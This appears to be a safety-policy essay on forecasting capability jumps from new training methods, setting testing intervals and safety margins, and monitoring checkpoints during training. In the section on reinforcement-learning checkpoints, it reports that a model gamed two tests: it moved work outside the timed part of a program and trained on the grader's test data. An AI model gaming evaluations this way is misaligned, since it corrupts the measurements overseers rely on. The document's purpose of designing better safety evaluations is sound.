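A developer that tried the new design only at 10^18 FLOP would find it worse than the old one and might drop it. The two designs perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Even at 10^20 FLOP, the new design's reducible loss is only 2% lower, and few people would predict a 24-fold gain at larger scale from that. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some real algorithms make small models worse and large ones better.

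The forecast is very sensitive to β. The next table keeps the multiplier at 10^20 FLOP fixed at 1.5 and changes only the new design's exponent.

| β | Predicted multiplier at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0.050 | 1.5 |
| 0.055 | 6 |
| 0.058 | 14 |
| 0.060 | 24 |
| 0.062 | 41 |
| 0.065 | 95 |

An error of 0.002 in β is easy to make because, over trials from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, it changes the ratio of the two reducible losses by only about 1%. The range would be even wider if the developer did not make the curve pass through a measured point. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% without this constraint, their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

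A larger trial narrows the range. If the developer measures a multiplier of 9.5 at 10^24 FLOP and is just as unsure about β, the multiplier it forecasts at 10^26 FLOP ranges from about 20 to 29, instead of 14 to 41.

The forecast also depends on the floor assumed for the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared placing a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, before or after each main step of the calculation. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before", and that design also scaled better across the sizes tested in the small trials. But when the researchers fitted a separate floor to each design, the extended curves eventually favoured "after", a reversal that disappeared with a shared floor. Estimates of the floor are unreliable until a model's loss begins to level off, so a developer should report its forecast under both assumptions.

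Leaving out the floor altogether is worse. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a curve without a floor underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50. That error is larger than the entire reducible loss at 10^26 FLOP in the example above.

### How well developers can forecast loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast. The company fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, and the prediction was very accurate.

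OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. These forecasts all involved scaling up a single method, which is easier than comparing an old design with a new one.

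More recent loss forecasts are accurate too. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to training runs that used little compute, then used them to predict the loss of 112 runs that used more. The best general formula was off by 0.6% on average, about a quarter of the error of the standard Chinchilla formula. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the loss of five models for particle physics rather than language, the largest trained with 113 times the compute of any run used in the fit. All five forecasts were within 0.7% of the measured loss.

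Even a 0.6% error in the loss changes the multiplier substantially. If the floor in the worked example is 1.5, the new design should reach a total loss of 1.928 at 10^26 FLOP. The multiplier would be 14 if the loss were 0.6% higher and 41 if it were 0.6% lower, even with the old design's curve known exactly.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range with each tenfold increase in scale beyond the trials. It suggests leaving some trial sizes out of the fit to see whether the curve predicts them, and repeating runs with different random seeds. A developer can do both before committing to the large run.

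### Why task forecasts are harder

Safety frameworks depend on what a model can do, which is harder to predict than its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance jumped suddenly, followed no clear trend, or fell as models improved. Performance on one common-sense test followed a clear trend in one study but was erratic in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

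Loss is easier to forecast than a task score because it averages over a vast number of small predictions. Individual skills may appear abruptly, but they appear at different times, so the average changes smoothly. A task score often reduces many probabilities to a single pass or fail. If a task requires 20 correct steps, and three successive models get each step right 80%, 90% and 99% of the time, their success rates on the whole task are 1%, 12% and 82%. A developer that has tested only the first model has little reason to expect the third to reach 82%.

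Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The score depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still fail the question because its confidence in a wrong answer has grown faster.

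Forecasts of task performance improve when the trials are closer in size to the large run. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used smaller open models to predict how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve mathematics problems. Forecasts from training compute became reliable only when the largest of the smaller models had used about a hundredth of the 12-billion-parameter model's compute. For a 10^26 FLOP run, that would mean a trial at about 10^24 FLOP.

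The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to a correct written solution. Curves based on this measure became stable with models that used about 100,000 times less training compute than the target, but the resulting forecasts were no more accurate overall.

Another approach is to train a network on data from past models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and detailed losses. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula, and it also worked on architectures outside its training data. Because it needs the model's earlier scores, it is more useful after the large run has begun.

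Dangerous capabilities are especially hard to forecast because small models may show no sign of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a partial solution that Snell and colleagues published in 2024. Fine-tuning on a task brings out a skill in models that would otherwise be too weak to show it. By measuring how this effect varies with the amount of fine-tuning data, the researchers could predict whether the skill would appear in models without that fine-tuning that had up to four times as much compute. That range roughly matches Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, but it is far too short to predict the effects of a 24-fold gain.

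*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses release dates and public scores to forecast results on tests of cybersecurity and AI research. It first compares forecasting methods on 38 existing models and six general benchmarks. The best method based on release dates had a typical error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 11 for the best method based on training compute. Dates probably work better because they reflect ordinary progress in AI methods as well as growth in compute. Forecasts based on dates cannot predict a jump in capability, but they give the developer an expected score to compare with the new model's.

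Predicted loss is the best basis for deciding whether to take precautions. If only the architecture has changed, the developer can look at what existing models with that loss can do. If no existing model has reached that loss, the developer has no good basis for ruling out a dangerous ability in advance.

### How much compute new methods need

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a company could notice new methods by watching for large research experiments. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and researchers could have developed about half on hardware no more powerful than eight Nvidia H100 chips. All the experiments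 in the original transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which save time and money but do not lower the loss at a given number of FLOP. The compute used for the rest has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If Barnett's trend continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so large experiments may become a better signal.

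The estimates leave out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at scale. That later work uses more compute and is easier to spot. Even so, a rule that required a report only for large experiments would have missed the first tests of the transformer. It makes more sense to do the check when a company decides whether to use a method in a large run, because a company makes few such decisions and each commits thousands of chips.

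### A review before the large run

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers somewhat behind the leaders, calls for a "pre-scaleup safety case" before a developer scales up a leading model. In it, the developer uses test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's behaviour to argue that the next round of training will not cross a capability threshold without the necessary safeguards. An internal committee and an outside organisation must approve the safety case, and the developer may not train the model further than it allows.

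The template leaves a gap for new architectures. A run with the same compute as the last one is not obviously a "scaleup", and a scaling law fitted to the old design may not apply to the new one. The review should therefore cover any large run with a substantially more efficient recipe, even if the run is no bigger than the last. The developer would file:

- a description of the change and the old recipe used for comparison
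- the results of all trials, including failed ones, and the settings tried for each design
- the fitted curves, with forecasts for shared and separate floors
- the predicted multiplier at the planned compute, with a range
- the largest trial model's scores on short tests of dangerous tasks

Much of this paperwork would exist anyway. Wang and colleagues ask contributors to state the change, baseline and test plan before they begin, then link the code, training logs and failed trials so reviewers can check whether the results support the conclusion.

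A researcher outside the team that developed the method should refit the curves from the logs, because a convenient choice of settings or of the curve's floor can make the predicted gain look smaller. The person responsible for the safety framework then decides on tests and safeguards, and needs the authority to delay the run. If the predicted gain is among the largest, an outside organisation should also read the file.

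The response should depend on the upper end of the range predicted for the planned compute. The levels below are one workable choice, and the figures of 2 and 4 match the effective-compute triggers that OpenAI and Anthropic once used.

| Upper end of the predicted multiplier | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Records the result |
| 2 to 4 | Holds the review and plans light tests during the run |
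| 4 or more | Also plans a full evaluation of an early checkpoint |
| As large as the safety margin, or larger | Also puts the next level of safeguards in place before the run begins |

The design in the worked example has a predicted multiplier of 14 to 41, far above the sixfold safety margin planned in Anthropic's first policy. The developer would need stronger protection for the weights and tighter limits on staff access from the first day of training. If the developer looked only at the multiplier of 1.5 in its largest small-scale trial, it would only record the result.

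When poor trials produce a wide range, using the upper end will often call for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The developer can avoid some of them by running a larger trial. If that doesn't narrow the range, a few weeks of extra security work is better than leaving a dangerous model poorly protected.

Researchers change their recipes constantly, so a committee that had to approve every change would slow their work and would soon stop reading carefully. Most changes are too small to need approval. By Amodei's account, the regular ones are worth only about 1.2×. Developers already run small trials to decide which changes to use, so they can measure the gains automatically and send only the large ones to review.

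Ten small improvements of 1.2× each would multiply to about 6×, so the developer should compare the complete new recipe with that of the last model it fully evaluated. This also avoids the overestimate that comes from multiplying gains measured separately.

Some jumps in capability, such as those from the Chinchilla correction and reinforcement learning, barely show in small trials, so the review would miss them. Developers should therefore never cancel a later test because the forecast was low. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large runs. A developer that does this can compare each prediction with the finished model's performance and, if the prediction was wrong, give a wider range in its next forecast.

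## Setting the testing interval and the safety margin

Small trials will miss some jumps in capability, so a developer also needs to test its large models on a schedule. It has to decide how often to test and how wide a safety margin to keep. The margin must cover everything that could make a model more capable between tests. With a six-month interval and a possible tenfold jump, the margin must be at least thirtyfold in effective compute. Testing more often reduces the required margin only to a point, because a shorter interval doesn't make the jump smaller.

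### What the margin must cover

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the developer tests every T years. Between two tests, ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by g^T. A new method may add a jump of J. After a test, customers, staff or a thief may also get more out of the tested model through fine-tuning, better prompts or better tools, which is worth a further factor E. These gains multiply, so the margin M must satisfy

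M ≥ g^T × J × E

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses ninefold yearly growth in effective compute as an illustration. At that rate, effective compute grows threefold in six months (9^0.5 = 3), and a test triggered by fourfold growth comes due after log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. If a new architecture also brings a tenfold jump within a six-month interval, the developer needs a safety margin of 3 × 10 = 30 times, and more to allow for later gains from elicitation.

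| Testing interval | Ordinary growth | Margin needed with a tenfold jump | Average wait from jump to next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2× | 12× | 2 weeks |
| 3 months | 1.7× | 17× | 6 weeks |
| 6 months | 3× | 30× | 3 months |
| 12 months | 9× | 90× | 6 months |

E is the hardest term to estimate. In version 2.2, Anthropic informally estimated the effect of post-training improvements at 3x a year. At that rate, a model that stays in use for six months after its test gains a factor of about 1.7, which raises the required margin from 30 to 52. After a year, the factor is 3 and the margin is 90. Anthropic also asked evaluators in version 2.2 to leave headroom for fine-tuning and theft in the months after testing, but conceded that these effects are very difficult to estimate. Testing newer models more often does not reduce E, because E depends on how long people keep improving the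 old model, and someone who has stolen it can do that indefinitely.

A wider margin requires the developer to have stronger safeguards ready earlier. At ninefold annual growth, a sixfold margin equals about 10 months of ordinary progress and a thirtyfold margin about 19 months. A developer that relied on margin alone to absorb a tenfold jump would therefore need those safeguards more than a year and a half before ordinary progress brought its models to the threshold.

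### Why a calendar cannot replace a test of the change

Even if the developer tested every day, making ordinary growth between tests negligible, it would still need a tenfold margin to absorb a tenfold jump. A shorter interval mainly reduces the time staff spend using a model whose new abilities nobody has measured.

A shorter testing interval also makes two jumps between tests less likely. The record since 2017 is consistent with up to one large jump a year. If jumps arrive at random at that rate, the chance that at least one interval in a given year contains two or more is about 17% with six-month intervals and 10% with three-month intervals. Two tenfold jumps in the same interval would require a safety margin of at least 100-fold.

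A developer can use a smaller margin only if it tests after the change has begun to take effect but before it has taken full effect. For pretraining gains, a trigger based on effective compute ensures this by dividing a tenfold jump into steps of at most fourfold. The margin then has to cover one step, plus any growth while the tests are running. For this reason, Anthropic paired a fourfold trigger with a sixfold margin in version 1.0 of its policy, which leaves room for effective compute to grow by half during the evaluation.

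At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute takes 2.2 months to rise from four to six times its starting level, but it grows much faster within a single run. In the 100-day run of the second 10^26 FLOP model, with its multiplier of 10, effective compute reaches four times the first model's level on day 40 and six times on day 60. If the first model had scored just below the level at which the tests raise an alarm, a fourfold trigger would leave the developer 20 days to finish testing before the second model might reach the capability threshold. A month-long evaluation would end ten days too late. A twofold trigger would start the evaluation on day 20 and leave 40 days. Version 1.0 allowed for a twofold trigger at higher levels of risk.

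Post-training may make a model more capable all at once, with no long training run to divide into testing intervals. The developer has to test the improved model before staff start using it, regardless of when the next test is scheduled.

### Anthropic's late tests and its sixfold margin

Anthropic's first year under its policy shows how hard it is to keep both a short testing interval and a measured safety margin. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

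Some of the evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about the new version, an Anthropic employee clarified that the under-elicitation had been significant, but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That distance made up for the weak testing, but it could not have done so if a jump in capability had already closed it.

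Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because their techniques could not produce confident ones. The company said it might need quantitative predictions later, but it saw little risk in this approach while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. A new architecture can interrupt that smooth improvement.

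Version 1.0 created the margin in its autonomy tests by setting a low passing standard. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the alarm level if it passed half the tasks. These rules are cautious, but they do not show that a model at the alarm level has a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. To show that, Anthropic would have needed a model at the threshold or a reliable way to extrapolate to one. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise margin, and used informal forecasts instead.

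*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticized the longer six-month interval as weaker than the original rule and objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full evaluation was due. Commenters also debated whether the interval determined when an evaluation had to start or when it had to finish. The old rule seemed to require each round to finish within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. One commenter read the new rule as setting a start date and found that reasonable.

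T should run from the start of one evaluation to the decision that follows the next evaluation. If evaluations start every six months and take one month, a model that becomes dangerous just after one evaluation starts may go undetected for seven months. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute can grow 3.6-fold in that time, compared with threefold in six months.

### How long a full evaluation takes

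There is little public evidence on how long evaluations take. Anthropic's target in version 2.2 was about a month. OpenAI allowed six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 it was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). One tester told the Financial Times that this was a time for more caution. The reports give the time available, not the amount of testing done, so faster, automated tests could explain part of the reduction. But automation cannot much shorten a trial in which human novices work through the stages of a task.

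Extra testing time is of limited use to evaluators who lack the access they need. An outside assessment in 2026 had far more time. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive or act against their users, planned a four-month pilot with OpenAI to examine whether models might act against users and whether safeguards would detect it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the project and limited access in ways that could prevent a definite finding.

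In July 2026, Anthropic adjusted its schedule again, allowing a Risk Report to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to be thorough without having to add very recent changes at short notice. The change also lengthens the possible delay, so a model deployed just after the cut-off for one report may wait seven months for the next, unless it qualifies for a separate analysis.

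More thorough testing takes longer, so a developer that keeps training in the meantime needs a larger safety margin. With a six-month testing interval and ninefold growth a year, ordinary growth before the next decision is 3.1-fold if the evaluation takes one week and 6.2-fold if it takes four months. A tenfold jump from a new architecture raises these figures to 31-fold and 62-fold.

### Frequent thin tests or rarer thorough ones

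Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposes starting any new method with much less compute than the leading model used, then pausing to measure the model's loss and abilities, because better algorithms and data have less predictable effects than extra compute. Automatic checks would become more frequent as the run grew, with intervals shrinking exponentially after 10^22 FLOP. Training would stop automatically if a check found a sudden change or if early results suggested that the model would far surpass the frontier.

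This would catch many jumps that a calendar would miss, but the details need changing. Hillebrandt gives 10^19 FLOP as an example of an early pause. In the earlier example of a scale-dependent gain, the old and new designs perform almost equally at that size, so testing there would give no sign of the 24-fold gain at 10^26 FLOP. A schedule based on raw compute would also start the frequent tests too late. With a multiplier of 10, the second model matches the first after a tenth of its training, so the frequent tests should begin before then. The developer can do this by basing the schedule on effective compute.

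Anthropic's experience supports the other side, since its teams found that a tight schedule crowded out better elicitation. A formal model gives a further reason to value thoroughness. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place dangerous abilities on a single scale and give a set of tests a sensitivity r at each level. If r is constant, the chance that the tests have still not detected a crossing when the AI system is a distance x beyond the threshold is

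e^(−r × x)

In one example from Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI systems advance one level per time step. A sensitive set of tests detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. A set with a quarter of the sensitivity takes 1.5 steps when it detects the crossing, and misses it in just under 10% of cases. If evaluators have built few tests for levels above 6, the weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for the sensitive one. If the threshold is above the level where good tests become scarce, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

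The numbers are only illustrative, but this last case is the most worrying after a jump in capability, because a model may reach a level for which nobody has yet built good tests. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that faster progress leaves less time to build either kind.

In their model, an unchanged test keeps giving the same result, so only tests that were previously too hard for the AI system add new information. Under this assumption, repeating a thin set of tests finds a danger sooner but does not make it more likely to be found eventually. Suppose each of three rounds has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three rounds miss it is 12.5%. If the misses have a common cause, such as poor prompting, that chance stays at 50%.

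When capability jumps at the same training compute, thin tests are good at detecting the change, because a tenfold gain should stand out clearly on a broad set of automated tasks. They are poor evidence that a model is safe, so a developer that uses them to judge safety will be reassured too easily. But a developer that relies only on thorough tests may start them months late.

### Testing in two stages

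A developer can run light tests often and a full evaluation when those tests show a large change. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed evaluations in stages. For some risks, a simple multiple-choice test might come first, followed by harder tests only if the model did well. Version 2.0 turned these stages into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one.

With monthly light tests and a full evaluation that takes another month, at most two months pass between a change and a decision. Ordinary growth over that time is 1.4-fold, so a tenfold jump requires a margin of about 14. With a full evaluation every six months and no light tests, the required margin is 36. The smaller margin is enough only if the light test detects the jump. If one test misses it, the next month's may well miss it for the same reason, so the developer should run a full evaluation every six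 months regardless of the light results.

The main drawback is false alarms. If each monthly test has a 10% chance of raising one, the developer will run about one unnecessary full evaluation a year. That is tolerable, and better than setting the threshold so high that the alarm rarely sounds. The light tests also need their own fixed dates, because "routinely" does not specify any.

When a model is close to a capability threshold, the developer should allow less growth before the next test because most of the safety margin is gone. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold.

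The second stage can also have a minimum length, to keep commercial pressure from shrinking it to a few days. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes letting staff use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer files a fingerprint of its weights with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those involving long tasks, memory or many copies working together. It would apply as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, even if training compute had not increased.

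Under this rule, extending an evaluation no longer extends the time staff spend using an untested model. The weights could still be stolen during the evaluation, and training could continue. annawang considered stopping training too but decided against it, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

### If AI speeds up its own development

So far g has been treated as constant, but it will rise if AI systems take over enough of the research that produces better AI. In the example from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, doubling the speed of progress raises annual growth from ninefold to 81-fold. The company's previous estimate, in version 2.2, was higher. It put average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year, multiplying 4.2x for compute, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for post-training. Doubling the speed would raise that to roughly 1,000-fold a year.

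| Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth in six months | Time until a fourfold trigger fires | Growth during a one-month evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 3× | 7.6 months | 1.2× |
| 35× | 6× | 4.7 months | 1.3× |
| 81× (9× at double speed) | 9× | 3.8 months | 1.4× |
| About 1,000× (35× at double speed) | About 35× | 2.3 months | 1.8× |

If a developer keeps its six-month interval while growth rises from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, the margin it needs for a tenfold jump goes from 30 to 90. To keep the margin at 30, it must test every three months, the interval that Anthropic's teams found too short in 2024. In general, the longest interval that keeps ordinary growth below a chosen factor R is

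T = log R / log g

Doubling the speed of progress squares g, which doubles its logarithm and halves the interval. This holds whatever causes the faster progress. If AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, g and the interval stay the same.

An interval set in months becomes too long when progress speeds up, and the developer may not notice until several models later. A trigger set in effective compute adjusts automatically. If effective compute grows twice as fast, the trigger fires after 3.8 months instead of 7.6, provided the developer can measure effective compute reliably and has enough evaluators for twice as many rounds. Automated research could also make large jumps more frequent, which would raise the chance of two occurring between tests.

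A developer can shorten the testing interval only until it equals the time a full evaluation takes. If effective compute grows six times as fast as in the ninefold baseline, it triples in a month, so a developer that needs a month for a full evaluation would have to start each one as soon as the last ended. If growth is any faster, the developer has to evaluate faster, keep a wider margin, or pause training while it tests.

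## Watching capability during training

A developer can run light tests automatically while a model is still training, and so detect a jump in capability within days instead of at the next scheduled evaluation. The developer needs an expected result for each checkpoint and a rule for how large a deviation requires a full evaluation. Loss is the main measure during pretraining, but it barely reflects what reinforcement learning adds, so the developer has to test the model on tasks during that stage.

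### Pretraining checkpoints

In this example, the same 10^26 FLOP model trains for 100 days with a method worth ten times the compute, but small trials had suggested a multiplier of only 3. The table uses the old method's loss curve from the earlier example, L(C) = 1.5 + 0.3 × (C / 10^26)^−0.1.

| Day | Old method | Forecast from trials (3×) | Measured (10×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.975 | 1.926 | 1.878 |
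| 10 | 1.878 | 1.838 | 1.800 |
| 40 | 1.829 | 1.795 | 1.761 |
| 100 | 1.800 | 1.769 | 1.738 |

On day 10, the measured loss is 0.038 below the forecast. This gap is nearly four times the measurement error of 0.01, so the developer knows that the trials underestimated the new method. The model has also reached the final loss of the previous 10^26 FLOP model. The developer can calculate a multiplier of 10, predict that the fourfold trigger will fire on day 40, and book evaluators a month ahead.

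Engineers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which makes the loss drop. A checkpoint from the middle therefore looks worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. To correct for this, the developer can compare the checkpoint with an old one from the same point in the schedule, or copy it and lower the learning rate on the copy over a short extra run. The figures in the table assume one of these corrections.

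Task tests take more effort than measuring loss, so it makes sense to space them by effective compute. The developer could run them when the new model matches the last fully evaluated one, each time effective compute doubles after that, and at the end of pretraining. In the example, these tests would fall on days 10, 20, 40, 80 and 100.

Testers can evaluate an unfinished model that cannot yet follow instructions by putting solved examples in the prompt, measuring the probability the model gives to the right answer, or briefly fine-tuning a copy. They have to treat every checkpoint the same way, or an improvement in their fine-tuning will look like a jump in capability from pretraining. Such copies mostly cannot complete long tasks with tools, so failure on these tasks is weak evidence of safety.

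### Reinforcement learning checkpoints

Training reward is an unreliable substitute for loss because it measures success on tasks the model is practising, and engineers keep changing the mix of tasks. A model can also learn to exploit the grader. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the general public, did this in two of the company's tests. According to its system card, the model moved work outside the timed part of a program in one test and trained on the grader's test data in the other. Anthropic threw out the affected trials after checking the transcripts.

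The developer needs tasks that it keeps out of training and an automatic check of the transcripts for cheating. It can compare the scores with those of the last fully evaluated model. Suppose reinforcement learning lasts 40 days and adds 12 points to a capability index, about the gap between GPT-4o and o1. If the gain is steady, it passes 6 points on day 20, which is roughly equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. A developer that tests only at the end learns this 20 days late. With weekly tests, it would find out by about day 21. It can detect faster gains by also testing each checkpoint before giving it to staff.

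Anthropic saves "snapshots" at various points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran its tests of automated AI research on an earlier snapshot that it judged representative of the final model. But a snapshot can soon be out of date. METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but its observations about an early snapshot date from September 23, 47 days earlier. A developer that relies on an early snapshot should repeat the light tests on the final version to catch any capability gained late in training.

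### How large a surprise should count

Index scores are noisy. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The lower end is 3.8 points below the estimate, which suggests a standard error of about 2 points on that side. The uncertainty is larger on the upper side.

Suppose a developer tests monthly, each result has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent. Under the rough conversion used earlier, 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, gains of twofold, fourfold and tenfold add 3, 6 and 10 points. The table shows what happens at different alarm levels, measured in points above the expected score.

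| Alarm level | False alarms | Tests to detect a twofold gain | Fourfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | About 2 a year | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 points | 1 every 4 years | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 points | 1 every 60 years | 15 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 points | Almost none | 160 | 6.3 | 1.2 |

An alarm threshold set at exactly the size of jump the developer wants to catch misses that jump half the time. For a fourfold gain, 4 points is a better threshold than 6 because it cuts the average wait from two tests to about one, though it causes a false alarm every few years. The tenfold jump a developer should plan for is easy to detect at any of these thresholds, so the choice of threshold matters for smaller gains and for several of them in a row.

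Testing more often or in more areas produces more false alarms. At 4 points, each test has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, so weekly testing produces slightly more than one a year. Five separate monthly tests, covering areas such as biology and cybersecurity, produce about 1.3 a year. The developer can reduce the number of false alarms by repeating a surprising test with fresh questions before it calls in the evaluators, provided the repeat takes days rather than weeks.

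The cumulative sum is a standard statistical method for detecting small, lasting changes. The developer subtracts an allowance from each month's surprise, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative. With an allowance of 1.5 points and an alarm at a total of 6, the method detects a twofold gain in about five tests on average, instead of 15, and gives a false alarm roughly once in 40 years.

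All these figures rely on independent errors, and are too optimistic if the tests share a weakness such as poor prompting.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend line

Trend-break detection applies the same idea to a series of finished models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the index scores of eight models that had each set a company record, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, roughly five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was 1.0 points above the line, within the margin of error.

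A trend line fitted to only eight models is uncertain. If the models were evenly spaced in time and typically lay 1 point from the line, a ninth model on the same trend would land within 3.1 points of the extended line 95% of the time. If they typically lay 2 points away, that margin would be 6.2 points, and Mythos Preview would not stand out.

An alarm set at 6 points above the trend would not have gone off for Mythos Preview, which scored just below that level. But the trend itself rose 2.3 points in the roughly two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above the trend's level when Opus 4.6 came out. A testing rule should count this total growth, because a model can also cross a capability threshold through expected progress.

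Anthropic's original analysis, in the Mythos Preview card, calculated a slope ratio instead. Anthropic took each model's best configuration and kept only the models that advanced the company's own frontier. Using each of the three preceding models in turn as a breakpoint, it fitted one line before the breakpoint and another after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Online notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reproduce the slopes from Anthropic's chart.

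| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio depends almost entirely on one new score. When the break is at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only the two months to Mythos Preview, so a 1-point error changes its slope by 6 points a year. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the slope would have been about 34 points a year and the ratio about 2.1.

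Anthropic knew it had few data points and wide error bars. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio stayed about the same. It also refitted the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at release. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

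### What caused the bend

Anthropic uses the slope ratio to look for signs that AI is doubling the speed of AI progress, which is part of its threshold for automated research. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 and were inconclusive, so Anthropic based its conclusion on its judgment of what caused the gains. It interviewed the people involved and attributed the identifiable gains to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. This was its most direct evidence but the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic did not publish the details, though it shared more with external reviewers.

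Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, the slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it cannot show how that model will affect research. Second, staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with the model as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the speed of overall progress. Third, when Anthropic followed up on early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, it found that the contributions were smaller than claimed or different. METR later suspected that the fourfold figure was too high, which would strengthen Anthropic's case.

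Scores from later models support the view that progress had not permanently sped up. In the September card, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 score 159.46, 160.73 and 161.98, a rise of 2.5 points in about three months, or 11 points a year. That is close to the old slope, although each score has an interval about 9 to 11 points wide. Anthropic now describes Mythos Preview as a one-time event that moved the whole line upward. The slope ratio does not distinguish a single step from a lasting acceleration when the step is the newest point. The difference hardly matters for a testing rule, because both produce a model that needs a full evaluation.

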